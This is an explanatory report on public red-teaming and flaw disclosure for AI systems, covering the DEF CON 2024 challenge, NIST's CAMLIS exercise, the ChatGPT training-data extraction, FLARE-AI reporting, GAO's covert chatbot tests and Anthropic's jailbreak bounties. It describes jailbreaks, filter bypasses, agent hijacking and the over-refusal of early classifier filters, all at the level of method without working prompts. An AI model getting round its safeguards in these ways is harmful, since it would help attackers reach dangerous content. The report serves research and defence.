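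That statement was the model card, a document describing a model's intended uses and test results. The organisers wrote a new card for the event and deliberately made its claims too ambitious. OLMo was supposed to support all common uses of a language model, while a second model, WildGuard, filtered out harmful ones. One claim, as a participant recalled in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, was that the system would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

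A single bad answer could not disprove that claim, because a model that refuses exactly 95% of such questions still answers one in 20. If the true refusal rate for questions about one particular group were only 90%, a tester would need about 150 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm. By the second day, the organisers were asking for hundreds of samples in the most demanding reports.

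Judges scored each report on whether the problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it conflicted with the documentation. For the top grade on significance, AI Village required a problem serious enough to justify changing the model or its card. The judges came mainly from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. They checked each report quickly and gave a full review only to those that passed, sending most back to the testers at the first stage. The software kept every prompt and answer, so testers could not show the judges only the failures.

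The hackers mostly ignored the wider scope and tried to get past the filter. Many arrived with one successful jailbreak and expected a bounty for it. After half a day, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the judges raised the main bounty tenfold, to $500, and offered $50 for a single prompt whose output contradicted the card. People could then mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each, so the judges had stopped paying for single ones by the end of the day.

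The changes frustrated one security engineer, who relied heavily on jailbreaks, but several conversations with the judges taught him to show a pattern. He earned $2,350, including a prize for the greatest body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small early payments. According to *GRT2 Review*, Farley won the prize for the number of reports but ran out of time to finish a fourth, which still lacked statistics and had too many prompts left to count.

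### Where the judging struggled and what the maker changed

The judges discovered during the event that they had misunderstood their own system. When WildGuard flagged a request, the software passed it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, and OLMo could still answer. The judges had expected a stricter setting, and a guaranteed refusal would have been safer. Participants did not know how the two models were connected, and in many of their reports they were unknowingly testing that connection. The usual worry is the reverse, that a test runs with stronger safeguards than customers get. The misunderstanding shows why a model card for OLMo alone was not enough, and McGregor and colleagues concluded that the documentation has to describe the whole system.

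Deciding what counted as harmful was also difficult, because the same answer can be useful or dangerous depending on what a person plans to do with it, and some religious images are taboo or illegal in one country and celebrated in another. The judges also had trouble grading answers in Japanese and Korean, so they required English on the second day. That made the work manageable but put many possible flaws out of scope. The judges could consult lawyers, and they suspected that they coped partly because most of the entrants were hackers with similar interests.

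The winning single report came from a CSET researcher with a background in both policy and testing neural networks. The researcher had also begun with a jailbreak, then realised that the model card was the right target. The card described OLMo as broadly useful and did not rule out legal advice, so the researcher asked OLMo about laws that do not exist, and OLMo invented their contents. The judges wanted 20 different prompts before paying the larger bounty, and the researcher added 12 to the first eight.

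In response, the organisers changed the card to rule out legal advice. They also published a complete comparison of the card before and after the event. No company did as much after the 2023 contest. The Allen Institute already had a separate page disclaiming legal advice, but participants had not seen it, so the winning flaw was partly an inconsistency between that page and the card.

McGregor and colleagues believe the new disclaimer "substantially reduces the likelihood" that responsible users will repeat the lawyers' mistake, but they had no data on this. A disclaimer helps only people who read it, and this one did not change OLMo's behaviour. They expected later versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the jailbreak reports, but the paper came out in October 2024, two months after the event, and contains no retest.

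The legal-advice case shows a weakness in defining a flaw as a departure from the documentation. A developer can remove a flaw by changing the documentation, or avoid flaws in advance by promising very little. McGregor and colleagues chose grand claims to give the hackers plenty to disprove, but no company has an incentive to do that for a real product. They suggest that developers list the uses they have evidence for and treat everything else as not permitted, possibly alongside a list of forbidden uses. Such a list would give customers more information, provided the developer does not use it to dismiss reports about things people actually do with the product. A standard flaw report, proposed in 2025, is meant to give such findings a common form.

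The raw data is public in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset*. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) cites the datasets from both 2023 and 2024.

### The NIST exercise and its missing report

NIST and Humane Intelligence began recruiting participants for a red-teaming exercise in August 2024. According to Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024), anyone in the United States could join an online round, and the best performers would test office software in person that October. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the organisers, reports that 457 people enrolled.

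The online round was part of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) pilot. Participants tried to make a television guide reveal plot spoilers, a meal planner ignore a diet and a travel adviser invent facts. These tasks stood in for more serious ones. In the instructions to testers, which NIST (2025) later published, a spoiler represents private or dangerous information that a system should withhold, so testers could practise without producing anything harmful. Obtaining a spoiler shows that the application failed to keep a secret under pressure, but a company might guard information about explosives much more carefully than the ending of a series.

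NIST also asked each red teamer how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, a count that OpenAI's reporting format did not include. Even with such harmless material, it was hard to judge whether an application had broken its rules. In the first set of judgements, annotators chose "unable to determine" 111 times out of 741.

Kennedy and colleagues write that the organisers chose testers for the in-person round from the 30 highest scorers, split them into two teams and gave them products from four owners. The round took place at CAMLIS, a machine learning and security conference in Arlington, Virginia. WIRED reported on it in 2025, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays that account, describes a slightly larger group of about 40 researchers working over two days. The targets were Meta's language model Llama,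 the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence.

The testers had to produce forbidden outputs in six categories of risk and judge whether NIST's list of generative AI risks (AI 600-1) was useful for planning such attacks. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in certain languages other than English, and other systems disclosed personal data or helped with cyberattacks. Some of NIST's categories were too vague to apply.

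NIST never published the completed report. Several people familiar with it told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected resistance to topics related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

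These explanations come from unnamed people, and no document has confirmed them. A former NIST employee also said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" under President Biden, so the change of government may not be the full explanation. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for very similar testing, so a general dislike of red teaming is an unlikely cause. The plan also called for NIST to remove misinformation and diversity from its risk framework, which is consistent with the suspicion that the topics were the problem.

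NIST published its report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025. The report, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, covers seven applications from five organisations, all in the television, meal and travel scenarios, so its detailed results concern topics such as recipes and spoilers. The results for the four products at CAMLIS remain private. Kennedy and colleagues described the design of the CAMLIS exercise and called its results scientifically significant, but their paper included no findings and referred to an "undisclosed" government partner.

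Company representatives attended the event, so the four owners had a chance to learn what was wrong, but others didn't. A firm that had built a service on Llama, whose weights are free to download, could have used the findings to check the service's refusals in other languages. Organisations that used AI 600-1 to plan their own tests never got the report's criticisms of it. Researchers cannot see how the teams arrived at the figure of 139, whether it means 139 distinct weaknesses or many variations on a few, or how many attempts failed. Nobody outside can ask the companies about particular findings and whether they fixed them.

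A government can run this kind of exercise and publish the results. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence tested AI systems for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. In 2026, IMDA published a report on a second exercise, in which more than 80 experts tested applications for data leaks.

### Open calls compared with chosen specialists

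Kennedy and colleagues argue that a company's own team tends to look for harms the company has already defined, and that a broad public group brings knowledge of how people in different places will use a system. The false-premise finding from 2023 supports this argument. The legal-advice report does too, since a company looking for jailbreakers would probably not have picked someone who wanted to ask about made-up laws.

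Letting anyone take part does not guarantee a variety of participants or attacks. The organisers of the 2023 contest had to make an effort to get a varied group, and SeedAI, one of the three groups in charge, flew in 220 students from 18 states. In 2024 most participants still attacked the filter, although the scope was almost unlimited. The $50 bounties drew people towards easy results, much as in the crowd exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. For the same reason, organisers of later paid contests had to decide what to reward.

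Specialists are better suited to testing when it is hard to tell whether an answer is dangerous. Chemists and biologists in OpenAI's campaigns could tell whether a technical answer would work, while a conference visitor with 50 minutes usually could not. The 2023 judges did not need such knowledge for most challenges because organisers had limited many of the factual ones to claims that anyone could check on Wikipedia. An open call about laboratory work would need expert judges, so the shortage of specialists would affect grading instead of testing. The CSET researcher thought similarly about law, saying that a developer would need a panel of lawyers whether it wanted to offer legal advice or to show that its model would refuse to give any.

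None of the three exercises gave an open group and a chosen group the same task on the same system, so comparing the two remains a matter of judgement. NIST came closest by selecting its in-person testers from an open round, but it then gave them different products. Selecting testers this way has the practical advantage of finding skilled people through their results, without depending on whom the organisers already know.

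### Whether anyone measured harm prevented

None of the exercises measured how much harm they prevented. The 2023 organisers counted successful submissions, the 2024 judges counted flaw reports and changes to a document, and the account of the CAMLIS event reports the number of ways around safeguards. Estimating harm prevented would require knowing how often real users ran into a flaw, how many of them it hurt, and how both numbers changed after a fix. The organisers had no access to data on everyday use of the products, and a rare but serious harm might not appear in such data for years.

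In a separate part of NIST's pilot, ordinary people used the applications without trying to break them, then filled in a questionnaire. Users of the meal planner reported whether it had given them information that conflicted with their dietary restrictions, and how likely they were to prepare the meal it recommended. Together, the two answers could show how many users might act on bad advice about, say, an allergy. However, users answered right after the chat, before they had cooked or eaten anything.

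## Reporting flaws without a contract: the 2025 proposal for coordinated disclosure

At DEF CON in 2024, a developer had invited hackers to attack, and judges read their flaw reports. But experts also find flaws that nobody asked them to look for, and then no agreement settles whom they should tell, how long they should wait before publishing, or whether the developer may ban or sue them.

### The ChatGPT training-data flaw of 2023

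On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on an unrelated paper when ChatGPT began to produce strange output. On 31 July, Nasr's team compared output of this kind with a public collection of text used in machine learning research and found long passages that matched word for word. ChatGPT was reproducing parts of its training data, in one case a real email address and phone number.

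In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a team from Google DeepMind and five universities reports that it sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August, waited 90 days, and published on 28 November. Ninety days is a standard waiting period in software security.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for about $200 in query fees, and estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as many. The model's training as a chat assistant had hidden the problem, so earlier tests suggested that it memorised almost nothing. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users, and as far as the team could tell, none had noticed the leak. Several people came across the same odd behaviour in early August, before OpenAI had heard about it, but didn't realise that the text was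 training data.

SecurityWeek reported that the attack no longer worked, but the researchers thought OpenAI had only blocked the particular input they used. The underlying vulnerability was that the model had memorised its training data and that an attacker could push it out of its trained behaviour. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that their concern was justified, using two new attacks to recover thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models.

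The team also had to decide for themselves who else should know. The attack on ChatGPT failed on every other commercial model they tried, so they gave its details to OpenAI. But the paper also showed that openly available models leak training data under simpler attacks, so the team sent drafts to the makers of those models. Most of the team had a large institution to support them if OpenAI had objected, which a student or hobbyist would not have.

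### What the 2025 proposal asks for

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors from machine learning, law, security and social science, proposes a standard process for reporting flaws without a contract. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers who find a flaw never report it, and that others tell only one developer.

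The proposal starts with a standard flaw report. The finder identifies the system, gives the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy it violates, and adds tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first. If the flaw concerns what a model writes, the finder should also state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. On this point the proposal is stricter than OpenAI's format for its hired testers, which did not ask for failed attempts.

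Under the proposal, testers get a checklist for good-faith research, and each developer publishes its own rules of engagement. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties (payments for reported flaws), has since written a standard statement that cites the proposal as one of its foundations. HackerOne defines good-faith testers as those who access a system only to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make the system or its users safer. A tester could therefore extract enough private data to prove a leak, but could not demand money for keeping quiet about it.

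Terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a broad reading of either ban could cover a study like the one in 2023. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the tester broke the rules of engagement. Testers would not have to prove good faith in advance.

Researchers who demonstrate flaws risk being banned as well as sued. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A researcher who loses an account may have to stop work even if nobody sues.

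The proposal's flaw bounties would extend bug bounties, which often cover only security problems, to safety and trustworthiness. Developers would also replace the company email address that usually receives reports with an interface where testers can report flaws anonymously and stay in contact while the company reproduces and fixes them.

The last part of the proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and send them to everyone with a role in fixing the flaw, such as training data suppliers, model developers and the firms that host the model. Products often contain a company's model without the public knowing, so an individual cannot easily work out who is affected. The center could also manage the timing of disclosure, since a flaw shared by several systems becomes more dangerous if one company reveals it before the others are ready.

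### One report for several developers

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turned much of this into working software. Its online form has six required fields, and a longer version has up to 30. Reporters first state whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form gives guidance on contacting the proper authorities and blocks the report, because holding or sending the evidence is itself a crime in some places.

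The table shows a completed report for an invented flaw in three invented assistants, Alder, Birch and Cedar. When parents ask in Portuguese how much of a common painkiller a child can take, the assistants sometimes give the adult dose.

| Field | Invented entry | Status in FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | A children's nurse with no ties to the companies | Identifier required, contact details optional |
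| System | Alder 4.1, Birch 2 and Cedar 7, through the free web chat | Required |
| Time | 3 to 5 March, with a time for each conversation | Required |
| Type | A hazard: no known injury, and no attacker needed | Required |
| Description | Gives the adult dose for a child when asked in Portuguese | Required |
| Impact | Physical harm to children | Required |
| Steps to reproduce | 200 questions in Portuguese and the same 200 in English, each in a new conversation | Optional |
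| Frequency | Wrong answers in Portuguese: Alder 14, Birch 9, Cedar 0. In English: Alder 1, Birch 0, Cedar 0 | Optional |
| Policy violated | Alder and Birch both promise to follow official dosing leaflets | Optional |
| Public disclosure | Nothing public yet; the nurse will warn parents' groups in seven days | Optional |

The nurse sends the report to all three developers, a public database of AI incidents, and a pharmacy chain whose app runs on Alder 4.1. The chain cannot retrain the model, but it can switch off dosing answers the same day.

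Alder's error rate in Portuguese is 7%, with a 95% range of about 4% to 11%. The comparison with English shows that this is above the model's usual error rate. Cedar made no mistakes in 200 answers, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so Cedar has a reason to run a larger test.

The frequency also determines how many questions a useful retest needs. Suppose Alder announces a fix and the nurse tries 20 questions. Even if Alder had changed nothing, the nurse would have a 23% chance of seeing no wrong answer (0.93²⁰). With all 200 questions, that chance is less than one in a million. Longpre and colleagues made the frequency and the steps to reproduce optional because testers told them that long forms discourage reporting. This is a sensible way to get more reports, but a report with only the six required fields would not contain enough information for this kind of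 retest.

The developers who advised on the form wanted more detail. A model may be available in several versions and modes, on the company's website, through its API and inside other firms' products. Most of the existing forms that Longpre and colleagues examined ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

### Why software disclosure transfers only partly

Software companies have had about 30 years to develop coordinated disclosure. When a vendor releases a patch, an entry in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists the products that need updating. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) found two entries about machine learning systems that the catalogue's managers had recognised.

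Some of the difficulty is statistical. A programmer can usually show that software has a hole, but people expect a model to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. The vendor learns almost nothing from one missed email, and even thousands may only mean that the filter needs more training data. A repeatable way of getting any email past the filter is a real finding. At the other extreme, some outputs are so bad that a single case is enough, and somebody has to judge the cases in between.

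The developer has most of the data needed to judge whether a report is valid. Cattell and colleagues warn that a vendor could reject a valid report by claiming the model is performing within its normal limits, which outsiders can't check. A reporter could also make a sound system look broken by picking out bad examples. They propose an independent panel to settle such disputes, an idea that the judges at DEF CON tried out in 2024. FLARE-AI has no equivalent, so it passes reports on and leaves the recipients to decide whether they are right.

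The definition of a flaw affects these disputes too. Cattell and colleagues use the same definition as the DEF CON organisers, who could deal with the winning report by changing the documentation. Longpre and colleagues count behaviour that violates an "explicit or implicit policy", so a company could not remove the nurse's flaw just by deleting its promise about dosing leaflets, but people will disagree about what an implicit policy is.

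A flaw can also recur in other companies' models, even if the models share no code, because developers train them in similar ways on similar data. Telling every affected company once may not be enough. Google, for example, repeated OpenAI's training-data weakness. A report therefore has to reach the teams that test future models as well as those that maintain current ones.

In 2018 *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* asked what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, none of which is as quick or as certain as a software patch. Most commercial models also run on the developer's computers, so users cannot see which version they are using. After a change, the finder can no longer reproduce the flaw and cannot tell whether the company fixed the cause or blocked a few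 phrases. Precise times and conversation identifiers help because they let the developer find the original exchange in its logs.

### The dispute over publication

According to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), the consensus in security is coordinated disclosure, while the consensus in machine learning is "zero notification", in which researchers publish an attack without warning anyone. Academics had some justification for this, because many of the attacks were on research models with few users and applied to almost every model of the same type. The 2018 report raised the possibility that people should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which would make private warnings unnecessary.

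That position is harder to defend for products with hundreds of millions of users, but the case for publishing eventually remains strong. Nasr and colleagues wanted to warn people against using language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards, and people cannot act on a warning that only OpenAI has seen. Publication also reaches developers the finder did not think of. And secrecy may not last, since other people found the same behaviour in August 2023.

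A deadline also puts pressure on the company. Longpre and colleagues cite evidence from ordinary software that vendors patch flaws much faster when they are disclosed. Without that pressure, a company may have little incentive to look for flaws. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) warned that organisations without established disclosure norms may prefer not to know about vulnerabilities in their AI systems.

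The argument against publication is that it can help attackers for much longer than it would in software. Details of a software flaw are of limited use once most users have installed a patch, but if an AI flaw has no complete patch, the details may remain useful for years, perhaps against a different company's model. Developers also can't withdraw a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Waiting 90 days to publish doesn't solve this, because the underlying weakness may still exist afterward.

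These arguments support different waiting periods for different flaws. The nurse's report describes a danger to ordinary users and would not help an attacker. Waiting three months would leave parents exposed without protecting anyone, so a week's notice is generous. A reusable method for getting weapons instructions is the opposite case, because the information would help attackers a lot and users very little. The 2023 flaw falls between these cases. OpenAI had blocked the working attack, the harm per use was limited, and companies handling private data needed the warning. Publication after 90 days was reasonable, although later attacks showed that the vulnerability remained.

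A finder can also publish the existence of a flaw and keep the inputs private. This protects less when the technique is simple, because others may find it just from knowing that it exists. Storing detailed reports in one place would also give attackers a good reason to break in, so FLARE-AI stores nothing by default. The reporter downloads the report or chooses who receives it. A reporter who wants somebody to coordinate a common deadline has to include a body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University among the recipients, which has long done this for software.

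### What developers had adopted by late 2026

HackerOne announced its safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. According to CyberScoop, it builds on a 2022 decision by the US Department of Justice to stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. The safe harbor covers work that may not count as security research, such as probing a model for harmful outputs. A company cannot withdraw the protection retroactively and should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith.

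Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older safe harbor for security research is on by default in new programs. Anthropic hosts its vulnerability form on HackerOne, but that alone doesn't mean it has opted in. A safe harbor also binds only the company that offers it, so a prosecutor or another company could still take legal action.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that its security bounty would reject. The program is close to the proposal but narrower in scope. It excludes jailbreaks but covers attacks that hijack an AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf), leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions.

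For hijacking attacks, the behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time. This gives testers a clear statistical standard, which 15 successes in 20 independent tries would meet with about 95% confidence. But it is a poor measure of danger, because an attack that works 5% of the time would still hijack about 500 agents if someone sent it to 10,000 people. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That condition favours flaws that can be patched, so researchers may earn nothing for reporting the ones that are hardest to fix.

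OpenAI runs private bounties for some jailbreaks, including those that concern biological weapons. The terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put all prompts, outputs, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI kept the agreement when it moved the program to GPT-5.6. Participants cannot disclose a working attack, the number of attempts or the fact that someone succeeded. Contracted assessors, by contrast, can negotiate their publication terms before they start.

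FLARE-AI is the closest existing system to the proposed center. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to its design, and several of the organisations involved have committed to connect to its routing system. Longpre and colleagues have tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had found earlier. The team has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

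Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by developers, public agencies and independent databases, looking at most of the forms between July 2025 and January 2026. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Three allowed anonymous reports, and of these only Anthropic's belonged to a developer. Many AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only two forms asked whether the flaw was already public, although recipients said they needed this information to set priorities. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

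### The government's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without any arrangement of this kind. It released its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 18 November 2026. Two of the chatbots produced plans for a mass-casualty bombing and the other two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible. The information was not new, but GAO judged that the chatbots had cut the time needed to assemble it from weeks or months to hours.

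All four chatbots' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". The public summary does not describe these techniques further. GAO also withheld model information and specific results to prevent misuse, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO named the four products but not which of them produced which plan. It disclosed the two scenarios, the general methods of attack, the time limit and how it checked the results, and ABC News reported some of the plans' advice on avoiding the police.

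These choices are consistent with the argument for withholding dangerous details. Describing the techniques as common still tells the public that an attacker would not need to invent a new one. Hiding which chatbot did what prevents an attacker from choosing the easiest one to exploit, but it also means customers can't ask a particular company what it has fixed.

The investigators assigned the scenarios at random and ran one test per chatbot. A single success disproves a claim that the safeguards always hold, but one test each isn't enough to estimate a failure rate or rank the companies, especially since the scenarios differed. GAO cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

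ABC News reported that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. Under coordinated disclosure, each company would have received a full report without having to ask, well before the findings became public. The report would have included the exact model version and the conversations. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. A test from April can't show whether the same requests would have failed in November. GAO could have published the results of a retest without revealing its techniques.

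An independent researcher with the same finding would have had fewer options. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, so the obvious route would have been its general form for reporting content, which does not allow anonymity. The researcher would also have had to use a personal account to ask a chatbot for bomb plans, then show that the plans were feasible. GAO did that with surveillance and help from a bomb squad commander, but no company's safe harbor would protect a private citizen who tried the same.

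## Anthropic's jailbreak bounty and the contests that followed, 2024 to 2026

A bounty pays for a defined result, so if nobody claims the prize, the public learns only that nobody met the definition.

Anthropic used bounties to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check what users send to its Claude models and what Claude writes back. They block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects from which a language model generates training examples for the filters. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

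### From a threat model to a rule for winning

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, consider a person without scientific training who wants to carry out a complex and dangerous process. They think a chatbot would have to meet three conditions to give that person an expert's abilities, and that a universal jailbreak would meet all three. Anthropic therefore made finding one the goal of its bounty.

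| What the novice needs | Rule in the invited bounty | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Help with most steps of a long process | One method has to answer all ten questions | An expert who lacks only one or two steps |
| Detailed and specific answers | Each answer has to earn at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer | Dangerous details missing from the scoring list |
| Reliable answers, since a novice can't check them | The method has to be reusable, so a string of lucky hits doesn't count | An attacker with a helper who can spot mistakes |

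To score the answers, Anthropic first asked a model without safeguards the ten questions. Software turned the replies into a checklist of key facts for each question, and a language model compared each submission with the checklist.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The payments partly address this criticism, because they rose with the number of questions answered and participants could earn money for a partial jailbreak. But the result Anthropic publicised, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, does not cover partial ones.

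### The invited bounty

Anthropic ran the first bounty through HackerOne in 2024. About 800 people applied, and the company invited 405 based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. It counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the filters had blocked them at least three times.

The test lasted two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and participants' self-reports that it took 4,720 hours of work, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total. The company described the design of the filters to participants and, for most of the program, let them resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed.

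Nobody found a universal jailbreak, as none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained more than five answers, though the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

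One report seemed to succeed, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let some text through after a filter had flagged it. Leaving this report out is fair when measuring how well the filters recognise dangerous content. But an attacker would not have cared which part of the system failed, and Anthropic's engineers later listed such bugs among the things that can act as a jailbreak.

The scoring was easier to beat than the filters. Many of the best reports earned points with long, technically detailed answers that would not have helped an attacker much, so the number of partial successes probably overstates the danger. The grader also had trouble distinguishing background knowledge from usable instructions, so it could score an answer too high or too low. The results also depended heavily on the choice of questions, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest one and only four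 answered the hardest.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to connect these scores to real harm. If a process has ten independent steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative. Real steps are not independent, and an attacker could retry a failed step with another method.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

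Anthropic then opened a guarded version of Claude to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels, and an automated grader judged each attempt immediately. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count seems to leave out anyone who didn't pass it.

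Anthropic offered no prize at first. On the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the last two. One, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a method that Anthropic considered borderline universal because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic added prizes for the runners-up and paid $55,000 in all.

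The grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions, and it regraded the work of two people who had stopped one level short.

### Why the results differ

The bounty produced no universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours, and the demonstration produced one in about 3,700. This difference could easily be chance. If skilled people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a test of 4,720 hours would have a 28% chance of finding none. Chance less easily explains why four participants answered every question in the demonstration, while the bounty's best participant answered six of ten at the stricter standard.

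Different conditions probably explain much of that gap. Participants in the demonstration could resubmit as often as they liked and learn immediately whether an answer was good enough, while those in the bounty usually got one round of feedback. The demonstration also had two fewer questions. Its filters were probably less strict too, since the bounty's prototype blocked so many ordinary requests that Anthropic could not have sold it.

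In some ways the demonstration was also easier than a real attack. A would-be poisoner has no grader to check the instructions and would have to follow them to find out whether they work. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger them and fix any weakness it noticed. However, a real attacker could take longer than a week.

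The bounty shows only that a very strict filter can withstand about two months of work by skilled people who get little feedback. It is poor evidence about a product that people would want to use. The demonstration showed that the demonstrated version had a universal jailbreak and that members of the public could find it within a week with a grader's help. It did not show how long a novice working alone would need.

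### Harmless requests refused, and the later versions

The prototype filters in the invited bounty would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. The bounty's rules did not count these refusals against the filters, so Anthropic had to measure the refusal rate separately.

An updated version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a change that was not statistically significant. It required 23.7% more computing. A similar version covering all four kinds of weapon had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so students and working chemists would be affected more than other users.

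Anthropic tested the updated filters with 10,000 machine-written attacks, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. These attacks were variations on known methods, and the public demonstration soon showed that people could write more effective ones.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe further bounties on four versions of the system. Their main change was a filter that judges Claude's answer together with the request that led to it, because judging the two separately had left gaps. To save money, they then added a cheap first check, which in the final version uses signals from inside Claude and sends only about 5.5% of exchanges to the more expensive filter.

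| Version | Attempts | Attacks that answered at least six of eight questions | Attacks that answered all eight | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap check, then a stronger filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
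| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings and the low refusal rate are clear, but it is less certain that the final version is the hardest to break. If it were exactly as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed the prizes and half of the questions, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

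Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the third version in more than half a million attempts. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final version received about 1,736 hours of bounty testing, less than half as much as the public demonstration received.

Attacks that get past the filters may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on the older filters while Claude Opus 4 took a difficult science test. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. This loss of accuracy gives some protection against a novice who can't spot errors, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one could reduce accuracy less.

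Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, gave participants practice questions with their scoring lists, and added a bonus for especially detailed answers. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. This follows from the threat model, but it makes Willison's criticism more relevant to the later rounds than to the first.

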